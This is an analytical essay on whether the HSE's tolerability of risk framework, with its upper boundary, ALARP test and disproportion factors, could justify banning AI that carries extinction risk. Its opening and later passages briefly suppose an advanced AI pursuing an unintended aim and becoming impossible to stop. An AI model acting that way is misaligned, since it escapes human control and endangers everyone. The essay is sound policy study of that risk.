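# AI extinction risk and the upper boundary of the tolerability of risk framework

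## The three regions of risk and the boundary at the top

Extinction-level AI risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. People who take this risk seriously usually describe one of two routes. A system far better than humans at planning and research might pursue an aim that nobody intended, and it might be impossible to stop. Or people might use such a system to build a weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, that kills everyone. Some authors group permanent loss of human control over the future with extinction, though it need not kill anyone. Estimates of the probability range from almost zero to more than one in ten, and there is no accident record to check them against.

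Governments license nuclear power stations and chemical works that could kill many people at once, so they have had to decide how much risk of disasters smaller than extinction is too much. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of safety at work, uses the tolerability of risk framework, which sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities in the top region whatever their benefits. Below that, it weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it.

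If extinction-level AI risk belongs in the top region, the case for a ban requires only a boundary that regulators drew long ago for other reasons and evidence that AI risk lies above it, not the claim that human survival has infinite value. Much of the argument therefore depends on what kind of boundary this is.

### From the Sizewell B inquiry to a general scheme

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. In his 1986 report, he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power. He wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It revised the document in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC's inquiry at Hinkley Point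 had examined it closely.

Layfield's word "tolerable" was new in this setting. Many experts had thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand, and some said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all. HSE instead wrote that final judgements about whether a risk is tolerable are for the people who have to bear it, not for experts alone. It left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

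HSE also distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating it. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. A risk can therefore stop being tolerable without growing, if the benefits disappear or people lose confidence in its control.

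The 1992 text contains an early version of the three regions, in the form of three tests. A regulator has to refuse a risk outright if the risk is too great or its outcome too unacceptable, and need not ask for further precautions if the risk is already so small that they are unnecessary. If the risk falls between these, the regulator has to ensure that it is at the lowest practicable level. The "or" in the test for refusal matters because it shows that HSE allowed for refusing a risk because of what would happen, as well as because of how likely it is.

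Regulators of other industries began to borrow the approach. HSE put out a general version for discussion in 1999, received more than 150 responses, and published the final text as *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE wrote that the framework can "in principle be applied to all hazards", but it gave numerical limits only for a narrow class of them.

### Walking down the triangle

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with riskier activities placed higher. An activity's height depends on individual risk, the yearly probability that the activity kills a given exposed person, and on societal concerns, HSE's term for the wider public and political repercussions of a hazard. No formula combines the two. HSE noted that no generally agreed weights exist for some of the things that trouble people most, such as the death of a child or irreversible effects on future generations.

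HSE calls the top region unacceptable or intolerable. It rules out an activity in this region "as a matter of principle", unless someone can modify the activity to bring its risk into a lower region, or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. The upper boundary is the bottom edge of this region.

The tolerable region lies below that line. People put up with risks of this size for the sake of jobs, cheaper production, personal convenience, or a supply of electricity, food and water. But they expect someone to have assessed the risk properly, using the best scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. They also expect the remaining risk to be not unduly high and as low as reasonably practicable, with periodic reviews because knowledge and techniques change.

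The broadly acceptable region at the bottom contains risks that people regard as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually ask for more precautions here, but the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

HSE called the framework a conceptual model. A risk that one society finds unacceptable may be tolerated by another, and the same society may judge it differently in peace and in war.

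### Why there is a top region at all

HSE sets a ceiling on risk, although it would be simpler to compare costs with benefits at every level. It bases this choice on three "pure" criteria that, according to research it cites, regulators in this field have used alone or in combination.

An equity-based criterion assumes that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it sets a maximum risk to which anyone may be exposed. If no control measure can bring the risk below that maximum, the activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A utility-based criterion requires a particular balance between the cost of a safety measure and the monetary value of the harm it prevents, and a regulator can deliberately tilt that balance towards safety. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

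HSE found problems with using any one of the three criteria alone. A purely equity-based criterion tends to push regulators towards worst-case scenarios "bearing little resemblance to reality", so that they overestimate risks, alarm the public and buy safety at disproportionate cost. A purely technology-based criterion would require furniture makers to install the clean rooms of a medicines factory. A purely utility-based criterion would allow any risk, however large, if the benefits were large enough. HSE believed that society instead finds some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits, either because the harm is too likely or because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

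So HSE combined the three criteria. Equity governs the top region, utility predominates in the middle and lower ones, and technology complements both throughout. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a factory needs another sprinkler, but a poor way to decide whether a few households should face a very high chance of death so that millions can have slightly cheaper power. The upper boundary exists to protect those households. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to a danger that everyone on Earth shares, including the people who stand to gain, and HSE was not considering that question.

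The argument over AI rests on the framework's sentence about extreme consequences. HSE attached no number to that sentence and did not say how small the likelihood can be before it stops applying.

### The numerical limits

For risks of death HSE did give figures. It calls them indicative.

| Boundary | What it limits | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Individual risk, workers | 1 in 1,000 a year |
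| Unacceptable / tolerable | Individual risk, members of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Unacceptable / tolerable | One accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | Individual risk, workers and public | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE based the figure for workers on observed risks. From the statistics in 1992, it judged that a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. A worker who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for forty years has a nearly 4% chance of dying from the job.

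HSE set a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000 a year, for the public, who do not choose the risk and are not paid to take it. That happened to equal the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes had wanted 1 in 100,000 at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant.

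The lower boundary, an extra risk of death of one in a million a year, is based on a comparison with ordinary life. A person's background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so the extra risk adds very little. It is roughly the risk people run by having electricity at home.

None of these figures captures the difference between a thousand separate accidents and one accident that kills a thousand people. For that HSE uses societal risk, the risk of many deaths in one event. The usual tool is a graph that shows, for every number N, the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. A limit on such a graph is an FN line. HSE stated only one point of it in 2001: an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. (How to extend the limit to larger numbers, and whether it can be extended to eight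 billion, is a problem for later.)

HSE based its 2001 limit on an earlier decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. It had surveyed them for their potential to cause a major accident among the people living nearby, and the survey led to improvements that reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers deemed the remaining risk just tolerable. The 2001 limit uses the same frequency but applies it to 50 deaths instead of more than 1,500 casualties. HSE said the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI system differs from a chemical works even more than a dam or a stadium does.

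HSE had reasoned more loosely in the nuclear document. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from this and from Canvey that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate where it had little choice. Society might reasonably demand a lower chance where it could refuse the hazard. The 1988 edition also set a figure of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. By 1992 HSE thought it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors would be too many, and it relied on a limit for each plant instead.

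### Below the line: ALARP and gross disproportion

In daily practice, the framework applies mostly to risks in the tolerable region, which must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This rule predates the triangle and comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal weighed a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice.

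Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains to new inspectors, ALARP instead puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, who must adopt the measure unless they can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law may therefore still require a measure whose costs exceed its benefits.

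The disproportion factor is how many times its benefit a safeguard must cost before the owner may refuse it. Suppose a shop has a steep stair to its storeroom, and one employee who uses it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fatal fall. A handrail that removed that risk for twenty years would prevent 0.002 deaths on average. HSE puts a money value on preventing a death by asking what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is £1 million. In 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million, which makes the handrail worth £3,300. With a disproportion factor of 1, the owner could refuse a rail that cost more than that. With a factor of 3 the threshold is £9,900, and with a factor of 10 it is £33,000. This calculation leaves out non-fatal injuries and any discounting of the later years. Since a handrail costs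 a few hundred pounds, the owner has to fit it under any of these factors.

There has never been a firm answer to how large the factor should be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major chemical sites, started it at 1 and mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum. The factor was to rise as the risk approached the upper boundary, but the circular described the way it rises as "still unclear".

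They also considered risks above the boundary, where the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. That would imply a very high or infinite factor, but they recognised that cost-benefit analysis does not apply there at all. This matters for the argument about AI because it shows that the top region imposes a constraint rather than giving safety an infinite weight. Just below the boundary, HSE puts a finite monetary value on reducing risk, at most about ten times the ordinary value on the circular's figures, and above the boundary it stops using a monetary value. Someone who rejects infinite values can therefore accept the constraint without contradiction, but they still need to justify where it is set.

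In most workplaces, nobody does calculations like the handrail one. Inspectors compare what they find with established good practice, and that is usually enough. HSE reserves first-principles reasoning for complex cases, and specifically mentions new technologies that could have serious consequences, for which relevant good practice may not exist yet.

### What force the limits have

Crossing the upper boundary does not by itself make an activity unlawful under British law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the courts decide whether they have. HSE published the regions and the numbers to explain its own decisions, including which new regulations to propose, and said that they were not meant as guidance to employers. The limits are "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense".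 When HSE concludes that an activity is in the top region, it considers a ban, on grounds covered in the next section, but imposing the ban requires regulations.

The limits also "rarely bite", in HSE's words. Most of British industry is far below them. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,400 in construction, so even in agriculture the risk was one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. HSE had derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control. Any hazard that came near them would already have provoked societal concerns, which often influence the decision far more than the number does.

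Risks in the broadly acceptable region can also cause more concern than their probability suggests. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is inside that region, but HSE enforced the rules firmly because some of the deaths were the fault of landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

HSE was even more lenient about purely societal risks. In its circular on chemical sites, it told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in such risks, and it labelled the top of the societal scale "uncomfortably high", whereas the top of the individual scale is "intolerable". This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a ban on AI from the framework alone, because the death of everyone in one event is clearly a societal risk. HSE has withdrawn the circular, so it is now only evidence of how inspectors once applied the limits.

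### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The framework has recently come under pressure from the nuclear industry, for which HSE devised it. In January 2025 the prime minister commissioned a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find out why British nuclear projects had become so slow and expensive. The taskforce made 47 recommendations in November. One, according to the summary of its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), was that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for the tolerability of risk.

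The Taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with plain proportionality. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, pointed out that this change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry. He added that the test had already met resistance in the UK's highest court, where a 2011 judgment contains the phrase "unjustified gloss".

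Ministers accepted all the recommendations in principle, and the UK government responded in detail in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March. The government said it was not reviewing the framework, which it called a well-respected tool. It said the problem was the nuclear sector's interpretation, which had become too cautious. Its example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources.

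An independent expert panel was then to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for use in the nuclear sector, and report by June 2026. Parliament was also to receive, for the first time, a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate", aimed at employers in the nuclear industry. A consultation was due by the summer, with final changes intended before the end of the year. It is unclear whether the expert panel reported on time. A different body, the reform oversight panel under Lord Vallance, held its first meeting by July, according to *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over HSE's nuclear work. The new methods should be fully in use by mid-2027, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

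As of October 2026, the 2001 text, with its three regions and its numbers, is still the one to argue from. The reform is about overspending on small risks. A statutory meaning for "grossly disproportionate" would change how much an operator has to spend inside the tolerable region, and the panel was to focus on risks below the broadly acceptable line. Neither moves the upper boundary. The panel could define "intolerable" more precisely than HSE ever did, but its definition would apply only to nuclear sites.

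## Two ways a ban can follow

Someone who wants to ban advanced AI because it might cause extinction can make two arguments, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the risk from building it is above the upper boundary. The second is that extinction is so bad that no safeguard against it could cost too much, which amounts to using an infinite disproportion factor or placing an infinite value on the loss. Either argument can lead to a ban, but they rely on different rules, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

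### When HSE would consider a ban

A ban comes at the end of HSE's procedure. If good practice does not control a hazard well enough, or does not exist yet, HSE considers the other options for reducing the risk. Occasionally none of them makes the risk tolerable. HSE describes two situations where this happens, and in both it concludes that the activity is in the unacceptable region.

It calls one of them "Intolerable risks: I". Here the risk is so high, and so inherently difficult to control, that nobody can find reasonable measures that "one could feel confident would work in practice". On this wording, a high risk falls into this category if nobody has good reason to trust the controls, even if nobody has proved that they would fail.

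"Intolerable risks: II" covers cases where HSE cannot allay society's concerns. Experts may consider the controls adequate while most people believe that operators will not always observe them, or doubt that anyone should run the risk at all. HSE wants existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms to establish that society holds these views, so an opinion poll would presumably not be enough. HSE does not require an estimate of probability in these cases.

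HSE found very few examples of either. It gave two substances as examples of uncontrollable risks. The first, 2-naphthylamine, is a potent carcinogen once used to make dyes. It turns directly from a solid into a vapour, so it is very difficult to protect workers from exposure. Regulations of 1967 banned its manufacture and use for any purpose, and later regulations kept the ban. The second is raw lead in pottery glazes, which caused what HSE calls unacceptably high levels of lead poisoning. Manufacturers solved the problem by using less lead, or by fusing the lead compounds into a glass and grinding it up, so that the body absorbs much less of the metal. These safer glazes became good practice, and the law then prohibited the old ones.

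As an example of a ban based on societal concerns, HSE cites the rule against employing people under 18 in some kinds of lead work. Regulations made in 1998 bar them, along with women of reproductive capacity, from listed activities in lead smelting and refining and in making lead-acid batteries. The regulations exclude women because lead endangers a foetus more than an adult. For young people, HSE relied on a public consultation, which confirmed that society was still concerned about employing them in this work.

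Both sides of the argument over AI can draw some support from these precedents. HSE did not cite an annual probability of death for any of the three bans, so a regulator can evidently put an activity in the top region without a number. But all three bans are narrow, and none required society to give up a whole technology. Potters kept glazing pots and smelters kept smelting lead, with different materials or different workers.

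HSE also commits itself only to "give consideration to banning" an activity it finds intolerable on either ground. It expects such cases to be rare because modern technology can control most risks, and because a regulator can often reassure the public with progressively stricter rules, up to compulsory licensing. If a hazard is already widespread, a ban is only part of the solution. For example, someone still has to remove the asbestos from an old building before demolishing it. HSE even allows an activity to enter the intolerable region briefly, such as when the emergency services are saving lives.

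### Whether cost counts at the top

HSE says that a risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. It is odd, then, that it defends the two substance bans partly by arguing that, since industry had good alternatives, the effort required to control the risk "would be disproportionate". That is how HSE reasons about the tolerable region. Its description of uncontrollable risks is similarly ambiguous, because the main text refers to "reasonable control measures" and the accompanying box to "any control measure". An activity that someone could make safe only at enormous expense belongs in the top region on the first wording, but may not on the second.

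A regulator can consider cost when it sets an upper boundary and still refuse to consider it again each time someone wants to cross that boundary, so the boundary is more than cost-benefit analysis under another name. HSE's maximum exposure limits worked like this in 2001. They were legal ceilings on how much of a substance workers could inhale, normally for substances with serious health effects and no identifiable safe level. HSE set each ceiling at what was reasonably practicable for the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. It then treated the ceiling as the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable exposure, and a factory could not justify exceeding it by showing that its own compliance costs were high.

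A supporter of an AI ban can therefore admit that cost has some influence on where the boundary is, but has to deny that the benefits of a developer's product can justify exceeding it. The two substance bans are still weak precedents for banning something that has no substitute, since HSE kept those bans partly because good substitutes were available.

### A safeguard at any price

Below the boundary, HSE applies a different rule, and it applies it to one safeguard at a time. The operator has to adopt a safeguard unless

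C > D × Δp × V

where C is the cost of the safeguard, Δp is the amount by which it reduces the probability of the accident, V is the value of the loss in money, and D is the disproportion factor.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies this rule to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small for a plant that could kill 20 people because the chance of an explosion in those 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000.

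HSE's documents do not quite agree on how large D can be. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, puts it at "at least 10" at the upper boundary. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE has no official formula and tells its staff to argue for a value of D in light of all the circumstances.

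An HSE engineer did once suggest a formula for the disproportion factor. Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, multiplied three scores and added 3. The scores are the logarithms of the average number of deaths per accident, of the expected deaths per year times 100,000, and of the ratio of deaths in the worst accident to deaths in the average one. No score can be less than 1. For a chlorine installation whose worst accident would kill 4,515 people, the factor is about 12.

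Suppose an activity has a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and cannot cause any smaller accident. The three scores are 9.9, 5.9 and 1, and the factor is about 61. This shows that a factor can increase with the number of deaths, up to extinction, without becoming infinite. The figure itself should not be taken seriously, because Goose devised the method for chemical sites and claimed no underlying scientific truth for it.

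If D or V is infinite, the right-hand side of the rule is infinite for any safeguard that reduces the risk at all, so no finite cost can exceed it.

HSE stops using the formula above the boundary and does not use an infinite factor at any level of risk. In a draft of its cost-benefit principles, HSE (2004) said that the operator must reduce an unacceptable risk "irrespective of cost and without the test of gross disproportion". The published version omits this sentence, but HSE still warns in the checklist that a cost-benefit analysis on its own cannot justify an intolerable risk.

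An infinite factor also does not obviously lead to a ban, because the formula applies to safeguards rather than to the activity itself. The simplest way to derive a ban is to count abandoning the activity as a safeguard. This removes all of the activity's risk, and its cost is the lost benefit. An infinite factor then requires people to abandon the activity, however large that benefit is. But HSE's guidance does not let inspectors use ALARP this way. If a business cannot achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE could not reject the design to stop the business, and the question becomes how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because there are usually several ways to achieve the purpose.

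A ban can also follow indirectly. HSE ignores whether a particular operator can afford a safeguard, so a company that cannot pay for a required one may have to close. This happens only to some companies if the factor is finite, but an infinite factor means every company has to keep buying safeguards for as long as anyone can think of another that would help, until it eventually runs out of money.

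### The same two activities under each rule

Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a regulator sets the upper boundary for extinction at 1 in 100 million a year. (This limit is invented for the example, and HSE has never set one.)

An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year is 100,000 times over the limit, so the regulator bars it regardless of its benefits or the cost of making it safer. If its developers find a way to bring the risk below the limit, they can apply again.

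An activity with a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction each year carries a tenth of the risk at the limit, so the boundary does not rule it out. Its developers still have to consider safeguards. Suppose one would remove a tenth of the risk, or 1 in 10 billion a year. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 0.8 lives a year on average. At HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million for preventing a death, that is worth £0.8 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developers have to buy the safeguard unless it costs more than £8 million a year, and with an infinite factor they have to buy it whatever it costs.

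The table also shows what the formula would require for the riskier activity if there were no boundary.

| Rule | Activity at 1 in 1,000 a year | Activity at 1 in a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper boundary at 1 in 100 million a year | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Most the developers must pay each year to remove a tenth of the risk, factor of 1 | £800 billion | £0.8 million |
| The same, factor of 10 | £8 trillion | £8 million |
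| The same, infinite factor | No limit | No limit |

HSE has updated its valuations since 2001, and its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives averages for 2024/25. A higher value for preventing a death would increase the finite sums in proportion and change nothing else. Counting future generations in the loss would have the same effect, as long as their number is finite.

A finite factor can require spending up to £8 trillion a year on this one safeguard for the riskier activity. But if the safeguard costs £9 trillion, or if nobody has invented it yet, the formula allows the developers to go ahead with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, which the upper boundary forbids.

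The safer activity has the opposite problem, which is knowing when to stop adding safeguards. Suppose its developers can buy a long series of safeguards, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining risk. With a factor of 10, they must pay up to £8 million a year for the first, £3.1 million for the tenth and about £46,000 for the fiftieth. The most they must pay in total is £80 million a year, even if the series never ends. With an infinite factor, there is no limit on what they must pay for any safeguard, even the five-hundredth, when hardly any risk is left to remove.

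HSE lets operators stop well before that. Its withdrawn circular on chemical sites implied a factor of zero for broadly acceptable risks as long as operators follow good practice, although they should at least consider obvious and cheap measures.

### Ranking extinction above everything else

Another defect of an infinite value is that it makes all safeguards equally good. A safeguard that halves the risk of extinction and one that reduces it by a trillionth both have an infinite expected benefit, so a developer using the formula has no reason to prefer the first.

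One way to repair this is to give extinction lexical priority, which means comparing options first by their risk of extinction and considering everything else only to break ties. Halving the risk is then better than removing a trillionth of it, but removing even a trillionth is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefit.

Bartha and DesRoches proposed this kind of ranking in 2021 as a model of the precautionary principle. It satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, except continuity. Under continuity, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. People act as if they accept this when they run a tiny risk of dying by driving across town to save a few pounds. Under lexical priority, no risk of extinction is small enough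 for such a trade.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that every model of this kind has at least one of three faults: it permits cycles, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A; it leads to paralysis; or it gives extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the situation. Paralysis is the most obvious danger with AI, because almost anything a large company does could change the probability of extinction very slightly, and a strict lexical rule would make that change override every other consideration.

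Someone who relies on the upper boundary avoids these problems but has to say where the boundary is. Any precise limit will look arbitrary for risks close to it. In the example, the regulator bars an activity at 1.1 in 100 million a year and allows one at 0.9 in 100 million, although the risks are nearly equal. HSE tries to reduce this problem by treating its limits as guidelines. It can also do without a number, as it did for 2-naphthylamine and for young people in lead work, but then someone has to judge that the controls cannot be trusted or that society will not accept the risk.

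The boundary also has to be above zero to remain a different rule. HSE's remark that some consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood" could be read as setting the limit for extinction at zero. Every activity with any chance of causing extinction would then be in the top region, and safety improvements could move it out only by eliminating that chance completely. A regulator that applied this limit would not use an infinite number in its calculations, but it would ban the same things as one that used an infinite factor and counted abandoning a project as a safeguard.

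## The case for placing AI extinction risk above the boundary

Several prominent researchers and politicians say that the risk of extinction from AI is too high to permit, and some of them want a ban. None of them seems to have made the case in HSE's terms. The nearest works share some of those terms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) uses HSE's word for the top region. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects limits from the codes for buildings, bridges and dams. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts Britain's nuclear limits with the practice of AI companies. These companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. The thresholds do not specify how likely or how severe the harm is, so nobody can use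 them to place an AI system on HSE's triangle.

The case therefore has to be assembled by putting the premises about AI from critics of its development into the form the framework provides. There are five arguments, and each needs one premise from HSE and one about AI.

| Argument | Premise from HSE | Premise about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Some chances of death are too high to impose, whatever the benefits | The chance that AI kills everyone is that high |
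| Outcome | Some consequences are too extreme to risk | Extinction is one of them |
| Control | A high risk is intolerable if nobody can be confident in the controls | The risk is high and nobody can be confident of controlling it |
| Acceptance | A risk is intolerable if regulators cannot allay society's concerns about it | Society rejects the risk, and safeguards do not reassure it |
| Exposure | Everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection | AI exposes everyone, without their consent, to a risk they cannot leave |

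A person can reject one of these and accept the others. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still believe that no company has the right to impose even a small chance of it.

### The probability is too high

Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying from AI is at least as high as the probability of extinction. HSE's limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years averages about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. A limit meant for separate deaths is presumably too lax for an event that kills everyone at once. But this argument can work without a special limit for extinction, because it depends almost entirely on the estimated probability of extinction.

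In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride to illustrate the question. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. You naturally decline the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He thinks Altman is obliged to show more restraint than the driver because nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes are far larger, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers.

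It is doubtful that the larger stakes put AI extinction risk above the boundary. The possible loss grows from four lives in the taxi example to eight billion, but the possible benefit also grows, from five minutes saved to whatever advanced AI could do for them. If it cured major diseases, each person might gain years of life. The taxi example shows that people refuse a 1% chance of death for a trivial gain, but defending the upper boundary requires the stronger claim that they would refuse it for any gain.

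Nuclear regulation offers better support, because regulators have already set limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compares AI with nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, Russell says, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

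The figures vary between occasions. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a talk in Munich where the meltdown figure was 1 in a million and AI was too dangerous by a factor of 10 million. That factor compares a limit of 1 in 100 million with the 1 in 10 risk that some company heads acknowledge, which is presumably not a yearly risk. But the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. Society limits the chance of a meltdown, and extinction is far worse, so its limit should be lower.

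Russell (2023) told a United States Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, that further development towards AI that matches humans in every relevant respect is an "unacceptable risk", given current levels of safety and weak technical understanding. He did not put a number on the risk. He later told a summit in New Delhi that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. HSE did something close to this for deaths at work and for industrial accidents.

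The comparison has two problems. First, engineers can estimate the frequency of a meltdown by studying how the parts of a reactor fail and how those failures combine. Nobody can do this for an AI system whose internal workings are, as Russell says, a mystery, so he is comparing a calculated frequency with an informed opinion. Second, Britain licenses nuclear reactors, so the comparison supports a licensing system with a very strict limit, which amounts to a ban only as long as no developer can meet it.

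### The outcome is too extreme

Someone who distrusts every estimate might rely on the outcome alone. They would cite HSE's remark, in paragraph 120 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, that some consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood".

This could mean that severity alone puts a risk in the top region, which sets the probability limit for extinction at zero. Or it could mean that the limit falls as the outcome gets worse but always stays above zero. The difference is easy to miss when the outcome is extinction and the probability is thought to be several per cent, because the risk is then in the top region under both readings.

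If severity alone is enough to put a risk in the top region, every activity with any chance of causing extinction belongs there, however small the chance. Häggström's example is crossing a street, which could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He would not object to a new AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of causing catastrophe, and he guesses that the chance from crossing a street is greater than that.

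The infinite disproportion factor has the same fault as a rule that forbids crossing the street, because it means no benefit can outweigh even a remote chance of extinction.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the arguments developers use to show that AI systems are safe, meets a similar difficulty. It notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the risk appear infinite. It suggests using ALARP, which would let a developer go ahead once further safeguards were grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. But ALARP applies to risks below the upper boundary, so this works only if AI risk is in the tolerable region, which the two sides dispute.

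A defender of the severity-alone reading could try to exclude the silly cases by pointing out that HSE invokes the precautionary principle only where evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis" gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. Nobody has such a hypothesis about a particular pedestrian, but there is one for AI, namely that a system far more capable than humans might pursue an aim nobody intended.

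This would spare pedestrians, but it still would not produce a ban. When HSE invokes the precautionary principle, it constructs credible scenarios and chooses controls to suit them. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control the chemical very strictly while still allowing people to use it.

The rest of the document mostly supports the reading that severity lowers the limit. The best passage for the other side is paragraph 40, where HSE says it may "concentrate solely on the consequences" if they are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain, but that paragraph is about choosing control measures. HSE's example of a hazard whose severity matters more than its probability is the release of genetically modified organisms. The regulations it describes for genetically modified micro-organisms require good microbiological practice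 but do not prohibit the work.

HSE is more explicit in paragraph 100, which describes "an increasing shift towards requiring more stringent measures" as uncertainty increases, depending on factors such as whether the harm could be irreversible or could affect future generations. Extinction is completely irreversible and prevents future generations from existing, so it calls for about as large a shift as any hazard could. But this shift is gradual, which would serve no purpose if irreversible harm automatically put an activity in the top region.

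Later in the same paragraph, HSE says it considers a ban where "the benefits cannot justify the risks". The top region appeals to supporters of an AI ban because benefits do not count there, so this wording is awkward for them. They can reply that no benefit ever justifies a risk above the boundary, so the condition is always met there. The text is consistent with that reading, but paragraph 100 could just as easily describe ordinary weighing of benefits against risks, with a strong bias towards caution.

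Paragraph 120 is therefore better read as a reason for a very low limit. The argument from the outcome then depends on the argument from probability, because a supporter still has to claim that the chance of extinction is above the limit, though this limit can be far lower than the one for a factory accident.

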